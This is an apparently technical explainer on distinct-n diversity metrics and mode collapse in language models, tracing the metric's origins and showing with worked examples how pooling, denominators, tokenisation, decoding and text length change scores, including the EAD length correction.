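# Distinct-n diversity metrics and mode collapse in aligned language models

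## What are distinct-n and mode collapse?

Distinct-n measures how varied a collection of generated texts is. It is the number of different runs of n consecutive words in the collection, divided by the total number of such runs or, in the original version, by the total number of words. When n = 2, the runs are pairs of neighbouring words, called bigrams. A collection that repeats one short sentence a thousand times scores close to zero. Researchers mostly use a low score as a warning sign of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few of the many acceptable outputs. They now suspect it most in language models trained to give answers that people prefer, but both terms are older than those models.

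### How a language model produces and learns its answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling picks the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which removes this variation.

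Temperature controls how much chance enters. The model computes a raw score z for each token i, and the probability of that token at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature stretches or squeezes the gaps between tokens, but it never changes their order.

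A base model has learned only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue next-token training on example answers. Preference optimisation comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the answers it samples score higher.

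Reward alone would be a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model which maximises expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

J = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. When β is high, moving away from π₀ improves the objective only if it brings a large gain in reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but it still uses a reference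 model and a β.

### Where distinct-n came from

Distinct-n comes from research on an earlier generation of chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that neural networks trained to reply to messages often answered "I don't know", whatever the message. One network, trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" as the best reply to "what is your name?", with an average log-probability of −0.91. "My name is Robert" ranked far lower, at −1.55. On the subtitle data, four stock phrases of this sort made up 32% of all replies, although "I don't know" occurred in only 0.45% of the training sentences.

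Li and colleagues attribute bland replies at least partly to the objective, which is normally to choose the reply T that is most probable given the message S. A bland reply suits thousands of messages, so it appears often in the data, while each of the many informative replies is rare. A network that maximizes this probability therefore outputs the bland reply.

Their remedy was maximum mutual information (MMI), which scores a reply by

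log p(T|S) − λ log p(T).

The second term is the probability of the reply whatever the message was, and λ sets how heavily it counts. "I don't know" is likely after anything, so it loses the most. Bayes' theorem turns the same expression into a weighted sum of log p(T|S) and log p(S|T), and this form has a simple reading: a good reply is one from which a person could guess the message. To apply it, Li and colleagues let the ordinary network propose a long list of candidate replies, and then reranked the list with a second network that predicted messages from replies. They trained both networks in the usual way and used MMI only when choosing among finished candidates. (A variant, MMI-antiLM, used the first formula directly and penalised only the opening words, because penalising the whole reply led to ungrammatical endings.)

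To show that the replies had become more varied they needed a number. They counted the different single words and the different bigrams in all the generated replies, divided each count by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies, and called the results distinct-1 and distinct-2. For quality they used BLEU, a score for the overlap in word sequences between a generated reply and replies that people wrote. These are their results on Twitter conversations:

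| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
| Baseline network, greedy decoding | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
| MMI with reranking | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |
| Older translation-based system | 3.60 | .098 | .351 |
| The same, with neural reranking | 4.44 | .101 | .358 |

Greater diversity, measured by distinct-2, did not always come with higher quality, measured by BLEU. MMI with reranking raised distinct-2 from .107 to .270 and BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22. (The running text of the paper gives the BLEU score as 5.90 for the same search setting.) But the older system, which treated replying as a kind of translation from message to answer, had the lowest BLEU score in the table and a distinct-2 of .351, well above anything MMI reached.

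Human judges agreed with BLEU. On a sample of 1,000 messages, they preferred MMI to the translation system by a mean margin of 0.29, and to the dull baseline by only 0.11. The judges were told to favour specific replies over generic ones, which should have hurt the baseline more than the translation system. Nobody compared those two systems directly, so the margins are only indirect evidence that the baseline was better. Still, they are enough to show that a high distinct-2 does not guarantee good replies, and words drawn at random from a dictionary would score higher on it than every system in the table.

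Li and colleagues also noticed that replies can vary in wording without varying in meaning. When they added an existing technique for making candidate replies differ from one another, only the wording became more diverse. For example, the network could now produce "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know".

### How "mode collapse" reached language models

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and the term "mode collapse" was first used in image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. Goodfellow called this problem mode collapse in his *NIPS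 2016 Tutorial* (2017), where he described complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. His example of partial collapse is a generator whose images show different views of the same dog.

Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MaskGAN*, trained a GAN to fill in blanked-out passages of text and measured its mode collapse by the percentage of unique n-grams in its samples, which is essentially distinct-n. For MaskGAN, 38.2% of bigrams and 88.2% of four-word sequences were unique, compared with 40.6% and 91.9% for an ordinary language model. (The paper's text describes the samples as film reviews, but the table's caption describes them as news snippets.) Fedus and colleagues interpreted the lower percentages as some mode collapse, though no two complete samples were identical. As with the translation system, raters preferred the less varied text. In blind comparisons of generated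 film reviews, they preferred MaskGAN's overall in 58.0% of cases and the language model's in 15.7%.

In May 2022 Korbak and colleagues described the corresponding danger for language models trained with reinforcement learning, which they called "distribution collapse". The term "mode collapse" became common that November, when janus (2022) borrowed it from the GAN literature in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. janus is the pseudonym of a researcher then at the company Conjecture. The post, on the forum LessWrong, collects observations of two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002.

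text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply to the question "are bugs real?" every time, even at temperature 1, saying that there is no one answer. The model gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it strayed from the template. janus also rewrote the middle of an answer by hand and let the model continue, and the continuation often returned to the same closing sentence. janus therefore claimed that collapse is more than an accidental lowering of the temperature.

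The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended in "due to RLHF", which was wrong. About eleven days after the post appeared, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation, which a commenter quoted there, describes its training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and identifies the successor, text-davinci-003, as an RLHF model. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. According to another commenter, an OpenAI researcher had said that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have learned their behavior through fine-tuning.

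Once text-davinci-003 was available, others at Conjecture tested whether RLHF causes mode collapse. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), compared a base model, the supervised model and the RLHF model on prompts for random numbers, using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two. One of janus's examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out early, also became weaker evidence, because the base model davinci had somebody leave in six of ten continuations at temperature 0.3.

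The test covered only a handful of prompts, and the post acknowledges that it was small. It also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published while the post was in preparation, does show lower entropy after RLHF. A commenter raised a more serious objection, doubting that next-token entropy is the right quantity to measure. janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that his team had accidentally pushed too far towards positive sentiment, and that ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it began. Such a model may have many options for each next word, and so normal entropy, even though all its stories end the same way. Detecting this requires comparing whole answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) later compared whole stories and reports a substantial drop in the diversity of meaning from base to instruction-tuned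 models. *PRISM* (2026) lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the causes of less varied text.

One LessWrong reviewer thought the main contribution of janus's post was to popularise the phrase "mode collapse". That seems fair, but the phrase now covers three different faults.

### Repetition, sameness for one prompt, sameness across prompts

A model can repeat itself inside a single answer. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) call this "mode collapse" in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. In their example, Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model sampled at temperature 0.5, writes one sentence about "the aestheticization of art" over and over. Such looping therefore doesn't require preference optimisation, and a lower temperature makes it more likely. In the Conjecture test, too, davinci was the model that fell into endless repetition, in three of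 the ten continuations.

Sameness among answers to one prompt is a separate problem, because each answer may read well on its own. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines mode collapse as a model's focus on a few high-reward responses at the expense of equally valid ones. janus's bugs and random numbers are examples of this. Per-prompt diversity is measured by sampling several answers to the same prompt, comparing them, and averaging over prompts. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that one reason the fault persists is that a user who asks only once won't notice it, because the default answer looks better and the loss is visible only over a large body of output.

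Across-prompt diversity is how much single answers to many different prompts differ from one another. Li and colleagues measured it when they pooled the replies to some 2,000 Twitter messages, and the wedding parties are an extreme example of its absence. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) gives the largest example, with 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models on 248 subjects in 15 poetic forms. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1% of content words accounted for between 46% and 62% of word occurrences, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison is rough because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and does not match the generated ones in form or subject. Matthews and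 Hamilton tested only instruction-tuned models, so their figures don't show how much of this similarity was already present in the base models.

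## How is the share of unique bigrams computed?

A distinct-2 score can reflect any of these three faults, depending on which texts go into the count. The calculation itself is short. Split each answer into tokens, list the bigrams within each answer, pool the lists, count the different bigrams in the pool, and divide by the total number of bigrams in the pool. For runs of any length n:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the pool) / (number of all n-grams in the pool)

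An answer of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so a six-word sentence has five bigrams. In pseudocode:

```
function distinct_n(answers, n):
    seen  = empty set
    total = 0
    for each answer in answers:
        tokens = tokenize(answer)
        for i = 0 to length(tokens) - n:
            add (tokens[i], ..., tokens[i+n-1]) to seen
            total = total + 1
    return size(seen) / total
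```

Take two sets of three answers:

- Set A: "the cat sat on the mat", "a dog ran in the park", "the bird flew over a house"
- Set B: "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the rug", "the cat sat on the bed"

Each pool holds 15 bigrams. In set A no bigram occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 15/15 = 1.0. In set B "the cat", "cat sat", "sat on" and "on the" each occur three times, and "the mat", "the rug" and "the bed" each occur once. That makes seven different bigrams, so distinct-2 is 7/15 ≈ 0.47.

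So far this matches intuition, but small changes to the recipe give quite different numbers for the same six sentences:

| Calculation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled bigrams, divided by all bigrams | 15/15 = 1.00 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| Pooled bigrams, divided by all words | 15/18 = 0.83 | 7/18 = 0.39 |
| Each answer scored alone, then averaged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers joined into one string first | 17/17 = 1.00 | 9/17 = 0.53 |
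| A full stop added to each answer as its own token | 18/18 = 1.00 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Single words (n = 1) | 14/18 = 0.78 | 7/18 = 0.39 |
| Three-word runs (n = 3) | 12/12 = 1.00 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Average over n = 1 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

### Which answers share a pool

The most important choice is whether to pool the bigrams from all answers before computing the share. If a researcher scores each answer separately and averages the results, both sets get a perfect 1.0, because no answer repeats any of its own bigrams. Averaging can reveal that a model repeats itself within an answer, but not that it gives nearly the same answer every time.

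*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025), which measures how varied the prompts in image-safety datasets are, calls the ratio within one text intra-distinctness and the ratio over the whole dataset inter-distinctness. Other papers use one name for both. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) pools a set of responses, while *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAD, a length-corrected form of distinct-n, to one text at a time. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines distinct-n over all n-grams "in the text", which could mean either.

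Scoring each text separately gives a one-word answer a score of 0/0, because it has no bigrams. The systematic review adds a tiny constant to the numerator and a larger one to the denominator, so such a text scores practically zero. Skipping these texts instead gives a higher average.

Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity differ in which answers share a pool. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give a formula for each. They sample K answers to each of N prompts and write Oᵢ for the set of answers to prompt i. D stands for any score that takes a set of texts and returns a number, such as distinct-2. Then

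per-prompt diversity = (1/N) · Σ D(Oᵢ), summed over the N prompts,

across-prompt diversity = D(the first answer from each of O₁, …, O_N).

Kirk and colleagues use 16 answers per prompt and 500 prompts. They call the per-prompt and across-prompt scores "per-input" and "across-input". For D, they use EAD averaged over n = 1 to 5, along with two measures of meaning. The across-prompt score uses only one answer from each prompt, so similarity among answers to the same prompt doesn't affect it.

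Per-prompt and across-prompt distinct-2 detect different kinds of repetition. Suppose a model has only one answer for each of three prompts, and the answers are the three sentences of set A. Three samples for the first prompt are then three copies of "the cat sat on the mat", with five different bigrams out of 15. Per-prompt distinct-2 is 0.33, the lowest possible value for three such sentences. Across-prompt distinct-2 is 1.0, which on its own would not reveal the collapse.

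Suppose instead that a model ignores the prompt and picks at random from 100 stock sentences that have no bigrams in common. Sixteen picks contain about 15 different sentences on average, so per-prompt distinct-2 is about 0.93, which suggests varied output. Five hundred picks contain almost all of the 100 sentences, so across-prompt distinct-2 is about 0.20. A model that wrote a new sentence for every prompt could score 1.0 on the same 500 prompts, and comparing the two models' scores reveals the repetition. Comparing 0.93 with 0.20 would be a mistake, because the model behaves the same way in both cases and only the larger pool makes the second number lower.

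Some papers combine the two kinds of sameness in one score. *D-PAGE* (2018) pools a model's paraphrases of all inputs. If the score is low, the model may be rewording each sentence in only one way or using the same stock phrases for all of them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What goes in the denominator

Li and colleagues divided the number of unique bigrams by the number of words, which gives 7/18 = 0.39 for set B. Set A reaches only 15/18 = 0.83, even though all its bigrams are unique, because three six-word sentences contain 18 words but 15 bigrams. For answers of L words, the highest possible distinct-2 under this rule is (L − 1)/L, which is 0.50 for two-word replies and 0.99 for 100-word replies. The choice of denominator therefore matters for short chatbot replies and hardly at all for essays.

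Most later work divides by the number of n-grams, often while citing the original paper. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) even describes this as the initial approach. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports distinct-2 "following" Li and colleagues. Two of its authors, Jiwei Li and Bill Dolan, had worked on the original paper, but its numbers imply the other denominator.

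The paper prints raw counts beside its ratios, so the denominator can be checked. Its 1,000 human replies contain 2,381 different words at a ratio of 0.176, which implies about 13,500 words in total. They contain 7,532 different bigrams at a ratio of 0.602, which implies about 12,500 bigrams in total. Each reply has one bigram fewer than it has words, so dividing by bigrams would produce this gap of about 1,000. Under the original rule, which divides by words, the human score would be about 0.56. The MMI baseline's replies average only six words, so its score would fall proportionally more, from 0.197 to about 0.16.

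A third denominator adds up the number of different n-grams in each answer. It appears in the formula in *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (Lippe, Ren and colleagues, 2020), although the paper's text describes distinct-n as the proportion of unique n-grams relative to overall sentence length. The formula in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) looks almost the same, but its denominator counts every occurrence. The two formulas agree for sets A and B because no answer in them repeats a bigram. For a single answer that reads "no no no no no no", counting every occurrence gives 1/5 = 0.20, while the formula of Lippe and colleagues gives 1/1 = 1.0. If their code follows their formula, repetition within an answer cannot lower the score.

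### What counts as a token

The way text is split into tokens affects both the number of unique bigrams and the total number. A researcher can count bigrams in the model's own tokens, which are often pieces of words, or first turn the output back into words. If a tokenizer split "cat" into two pieces, each answer in set B would have six bigrams, five of them common to all three answers, and distinct-2 would drop to 8/18 = 0.44. If it split only "mat", "rug" and "bed" into two pieces each, with no piece in common, distinct-2 would rise to 10/18 = 0.56. There is therefore no general rule for converting a score on word pieces into a score on words.

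Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, counted words for English and word pieces for Japanese, because they found no Japanese word tokenizer suited to tweets. Human replies on Twitter had a distinct-2 of 57.3% in English and 71.0% in Japanese. These scores can't establish whether Japanese users write more varied replies, because the tokens differ as well as the language.

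Adding the same full stop to every answer in set B makes the answers no more varied, but if the tokenizer treats the full stop as a separate token, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.56, because "mat", "rug" and "bed" each form a second bigram that occurs nowhere else. If just one of the three answers began with "The", there would be eight different bigrams in a case-sensitive count, and the score would be 0.53. A start-of-answer marker left in by accident would add the same bigram three times and lower the score to 8/18 = 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues removed start, end, padding and unknown-word symbols before counting.

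The right choice of tokens can depend on the task. Lippe and colleagues work on booking assistants, whose answers must contain particular details, and count each detail as one token regardless of its length. Otherwise, the name "West Side Hotel" would add three words to every answer about that hotel.

Code can also create bigrams that appear in none of the answers. If a program joins all the answers into one string before it lists the bigrams, set B gains "mat the" and "rug the", and distinct-2 rises to 9/17 = 0.53. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) notes that there is no standard way to measure lexical diversity, and defines its n-gram diversity score on such a joined string. It also adds the ratios for n = 1 to 4 instead of averaging them, so the maximum is 4. Set A scores 3.78 and set B 2.28. The joins add few bigrams when texts are of realistic length, but they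 can add a noticeable share when replies are very short.

### Which n

Distinct-1 measures the range of vocabulary. Set A scores lower on it for reusing "the" and "a", which any English text must do. As n grows, the score responds less to common words and more to repeated phrases, but high scores also become easier to get. For set B, the score rises from 0.39 at n = 1 to 0.67 at n = 5. At n = 6, where each answer is a single run, it reaches 1.0 because no two of the three sentences are identical. An average over n = 1 to 5 avoids relying on one length but is harder to interpret.

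*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* and *TokenRatio* (2026) both mainly report distinct-1. *TokenRatio* compares preference-optimised models on 100 prompts. The model trained with TISDPO, a variant of DPO, had the most overlap between its answers and the lowest entropy, but distinct-1 alone did not fully reveal the collapse. A model can use a wide vocabulary and still combine the words in the same few ways. Distinct-2 is more likely to detect this, though it only counts pairs of neighbouring words.

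### Decoding and the number of answers

Distinct-n is computed on a sample of text, which depends on both the model and the decoding method. Suppose a model always begins "the cat sat on the" and then gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "rug" 0.3 and "bed" 0.1. Greedy decoding produces three copies of the same sentence, with a distinct-2 of 0.33. Sets of three random samples average 0.37 at temperature 0.5, 0.39 at temperature 1 and 0.40 at temperature 2.

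Top-p sampling has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.9 it would never produce "bed", and the average score would be 0.38. These differences are small because only one word can vary. In a real answer almost every word can vary, so the differences can be much larger.

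Beam search, another common method, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. It tends to lower diversity, which is why the baseline network of Li and colleagues scored higher on distinct-2 with greedy decoding, and why Nakamura and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their models. But a wide beam doesn't always reduce diversity. Baheti and colleagues used a second model to choose among the answers the beam found, and widening the beam from 10 to 200 raised distinct-2 from 0.327 to 0.465, presumably because there were more unusual candidates to choose from.

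Comparing models at a single setting is therefore risky. If model X scores higher than model Y at temperature 1, raising Y's temperature may close the gap, though it may also lower quality. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) addresses this by running a DPO model and a modified version of it at several temperatures and plotting reward against diversity for each. The plot shows which model gets higher reward at the same level of diversity. It uses a diversity measure other than distinct-n, but the same procedure would work with distinct-n.

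The number of answers affects distinct-2 even when the decoding settings are fixed. If set B grew to k answers, each with a new last word, its distinct-2 would be (4 + k)/(5k). Lippe and colleagues draw eight answers for each test case, and at k = 8 the score would be 0.30. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) draws 16 for each mathematics problem, as Kirk and colleagues do for each prompt, and at k = 16 the score would be 0.25. At k = 100 it would be 0.21, although every answer would still end in a new word. Longer answers also enlarge the pool of bigrams and usually lower the score.

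### What a paper has to report

When authors copy a score from an earlier paper, several of these choices can differ at once. Nakamura and colleagues list a distinct-2 of 6.6% for MMI, taken from Li and colleagues, in the same table as 25.9% for their own MMI model. Both models were trained on film subtitles, but the older score has words in the denominator and comes from beam search on about 2,000 test messages, while the newer one has bigrams in the denominator and comes from greedy decoding on 10,000.

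The denominator explains only a little of the difference. If the reported average length of 5.32 counts words, dividing by words would lower 25.9% to about 21%. The larger test set should have lowered the newer score. The models and test conversations also differed, so the table doesn't show how much of the fourfold gap is a real gain in diversity. Nakamura and colleagues warn that the earlier studies used different numbers of examples.

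For others to reproduce a distinct-n score, a paper needs to state:

- the value or values of n, whether the score is an average or a sum over them, and whether it is a fraction or a percentage;
- whether the denominator counts words, all n-grams, or the different n-grams in each answer;
- which answers share a pool, and what is averaged afterwards;
- the tokenizer, the treatment of case, punctuation and special markers, and the rule for answers shorter than n tokens;
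- whether n-grams can run from one answer into the next;
- the prompts, the number of answers to each, and the decoding method with its temperature, top-p, beam size and length limit;
- the average length of the answers, without which, according to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, scores are not meaningfully comparable.

The raw counts are also worth printing because they made it possible to check Baheti and colleagues' denominator. For set B, the description would read: "Distinct-2 is the number of different bigrams divided by the total number of bigrams, 7/15 = 0.47. The bigrams come from one pool of three six-word answers to one prompt. Words are lower-case and split at spaces. The bigrams include no punctuation or markers, and none spans two answers."

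## Why do longer texts score lower, and how is that corrected?

Distinct-n usually falls as a collection of text grows, even if the new text is as varied as the old. Each additional n-gram adds one to the denominator, but it adds one to the numerator only if it has not occurred before. Suppose the first 1,000 bigrams from a model include 600 different ones, and the next 1,000 from the same model add 450 new ones. Distinct-2 drops from 0.60 to 1,050/2,000 ≈ 0.53.

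Distinct-n falls with length for any source that draws its tokens at random from a fixed distribution. As more tokens are seen, the next one is less likely to be new. The expected ratio after C tokens is the average of those chances over all C positions, so each further token lowers it. Distinct-2 also falls, but more slowly than distinct-1, because there are far more possible bigrams than single words.

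Li and colleagues divided by length to avoid favouring long replies, but this overcorrects.

### The type-token ratio

Language researchers knew long before chatbots that longer texts score lower. Their type-token ratio, which is the same as distinct-1, divides the number of different words (types) by the total number of words (tokens). Psycholinguists used it to assess the speech of children with communication disorders, and the ratio fell as a child said more. For early uses of this kind, Liu and colleagues cite a 1944 monograph by John Chotlos, though its title refers to written language samples, and the 2004 book *Lexical Diversity and Language Development* by David Malvern and colleagues.

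The ratio can therefore rank two children in the wrong order. A child who says 50 words, 30 of them different, scores 0.60, while a child who says 200 words, 80 of them different, scores 0.40 despite using many more different words. The second child's first 50 words might well have scored 0.60 too.

The same thing happens with generated text. Liu and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles, each set containing sentences of a single length, and distinct-1 fell sharply as that length increased. They point out that developers can easily change the length of a model's answers through decoding settings, such as a length penalty. A system could then get a higher distinct-n score than other systems just because its answers are shorter.

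### The expected number of different tokens

Liu and colleagues' remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), keeps the numerator but divides it by the number of different tokens expected in a text of the same length, rather than by the total number of tokens.

Ideally, that expected number would come from real language. But this requires the probability that a given token never appears in any answer, which Liu and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate. The result would also differ between kinds of text. They therefore assumed that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position, which gives the largest expected number of different tokens. They then hypothesised that the expected number for real text grows roughly in proportion to this upper bound.

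With a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of C tokens, the derivation takes four steps:

1. A single draw misses a particular token with probability (V − 1)/V.
2. All C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C.
3. It therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C.
4. Adding this probability over all V tokens gives the expected number of different tokens, V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

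If N is the number of different tokens actually found, then

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

If a model draws evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the expected number of different tokens is about 632 in ten answers of 100 tokens each (C = 1,000) and about 865 in ten answers of 200 tokens each (C = 2,000). Plain distinct-1 falls from 0.63 to 0.43 because the answers are longer. EAD is about 1 in both cases, since the actual count will be close to the expected one.

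The size of the correction depends on how C compares with V. If C is much smaller than V, random draws rarely repeat a token, so the expected number of distinct tokens is almost C and EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. If C is much larger than V, the expected number is almost V, and EAD is close to N/V, the share of the vocabulary that the text uses.

### Ten dialogue systems and their human ratings

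To test EAD, Liu and colleagues took replies from ten dialogue systems on two datasets, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and OpenSubtitles (film dialogue). Crowd workers compared groups of 15 replies, one group from each system, and gave each group a diversity score. There were 100 groups per system, and at least three workers rated each one. Liu and colleagues then correlated the average ratings with distinct-1 and with EAD:

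| Dataset | Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | distinct-1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog | EAD | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| OpenSubtitles | distinct-1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| OpenSubtitles | EAD | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only how the two sets rank the systems. EAD does better in all six comparisons, with the largest gains in the rank coefficients on DailyDialog.

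The scores of individual systems show where those gains come from. On DailyDialog, the CE system wrote the shortest replies, averaging 8.29 tokens, and Face wrote some of the longest, averaging 10.62. CE scored slightly higher than Face on distinct-1 (1.67 to 1.63), but Face scored higher on EAD (3.79 to 3.31) and with human raters (5.26 to 4.14). Two other systems, UL and CP, tied at 2.35 on distinct-1, but UL scored higher on EAD (5.23 to 4.80). UL also had longer replies and a higher human rating (5.35 to 5.08, which the paper's running text misreports as the EAD scores). EAD should correct scores in this way if the reasoning behind it is sound.

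EAD changes the ranking much less on OpenSubtitles. The order is the same as under distinct-1, except that two neighbouring systems, LS and UL, swap places. This swap accounts for the whole rise in the Spearman correlation from 0.62 to 0.65, and the human ratings of the two systems are 5.04 and 5.00.

Ten systems are too few to show whether EAD improves on distinct-1. On DailyDialog, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 for distinct-1 and from about 0 to 0.9 for EAD. Liu and colleagues mark distinct-1's correlation of 0.42 as significant at the 10% level, but its p-value should be about 0.23. Because both correlations come from the same ten systems, the improvement could be real even though the intervals overlap. But the paper tests only whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the two differ from each other.

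The instructions to the raters are a more serious concern. Liu and colleagues told workers to judge whether a sentence was diverse for its length rather than count its different words, because new words are harder to add as a sentence gets longer. This is the same adjustment that EAD makes. The ratings can show that EAD adjusts for length in roughly the way people do, but they are not independent evidence that people judge diversity this way unprompted. Liu and colleagues also discarded workers whose scores correlated below 0.65 with the average, so the remaining ratings may overstate how much the workers agreed.

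### What the uniform assumption costs

Tokens in real text are far from uniformly distributed, so EAD still depends on length. The table below gives the expected scores for three invented models with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. The first draws evenly from all 1,000. The second draws evenly from only 100. The third draws from ten common tokens half the time and evenly from the other 990 the rest of the time.

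| Tokens in the pool | Even model, distinct-1 | Even model, EAD | 100-token model, EAD | Common-token model, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

As text gets longer, EAD drops steeply for the 100-token model, much as distinct-1 does, but rises for the common-token model, because a long enough text eventually includes all the rare tokens. So EAD can be biased against longer text or in favour of it, depending on how the model uses its vocabulary. How similar any two of these models look would also depend on how much text a researcher collected.

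Liu and colleagues tested how EAD changes with text length. Part of their evidence uses an artificial distribution, but the formula they give for it is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, so EAD was almost certain to stay level there. Their results on natural text are more informative. They report that EAD holds steady on large open-domain sources such as OpenSubtitles and Reddit, but declines with length on Twitter. They suggest that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words. They consider it unfair to use EAD on such data for systems that write longer texts, and advise plotting EAD against length on the training data before relying on it.

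EAD corrects very little for length when the pool of text is small. Kirk and colleagues adopted it to remove the bias towards shorter outputs, but their per-prompt score uses only 16 answers at a time. Liu and colleagues recommend setting V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, as a common standard. With that value and 16 answers of 100 tokens each, a pool of 1,600 tokens, single-token EAD is only 2.6% higher than distinct-1. At 200 tokens per answer, it is 5.3% higher. If this doubling in length raises the number of different tokens by half, distinct-1 falls by 25% and EAD by 23%, so almost all the bias remains.

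The test on dialogue systems, by contrast, used large pools. AdaLab, the most varied system on DailyDialog, scored 3.96 on distinct-1 and 9.63 on EAD, which is about 2.4 times higher. The formula gives that ratio when all 5,800 test replies, at 11.3 tokens each, are pooled into roughly 65,500 tokens, or twice the vocabulary. The evidence for EAD therefore comes from pools some forty times larger than 16 answers of 100 tokens. In the notes to their published code, Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for distinct*, Liu and colleagues advise against scoring a small group of sentences, because the result is sensitive to their length and number.

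### Choosing V, and the trouble with bigrams

An example in the same notes shows how much V matters. Five short replies have a distinct-1 of 0.65 and an EAD of 0.99. The code took V from a dataset of eight sentences, which works out at 28 different tokens. With V = 50,257, the value in the card's other example, their EAD would also be 0.65, so the correction would have no effect.

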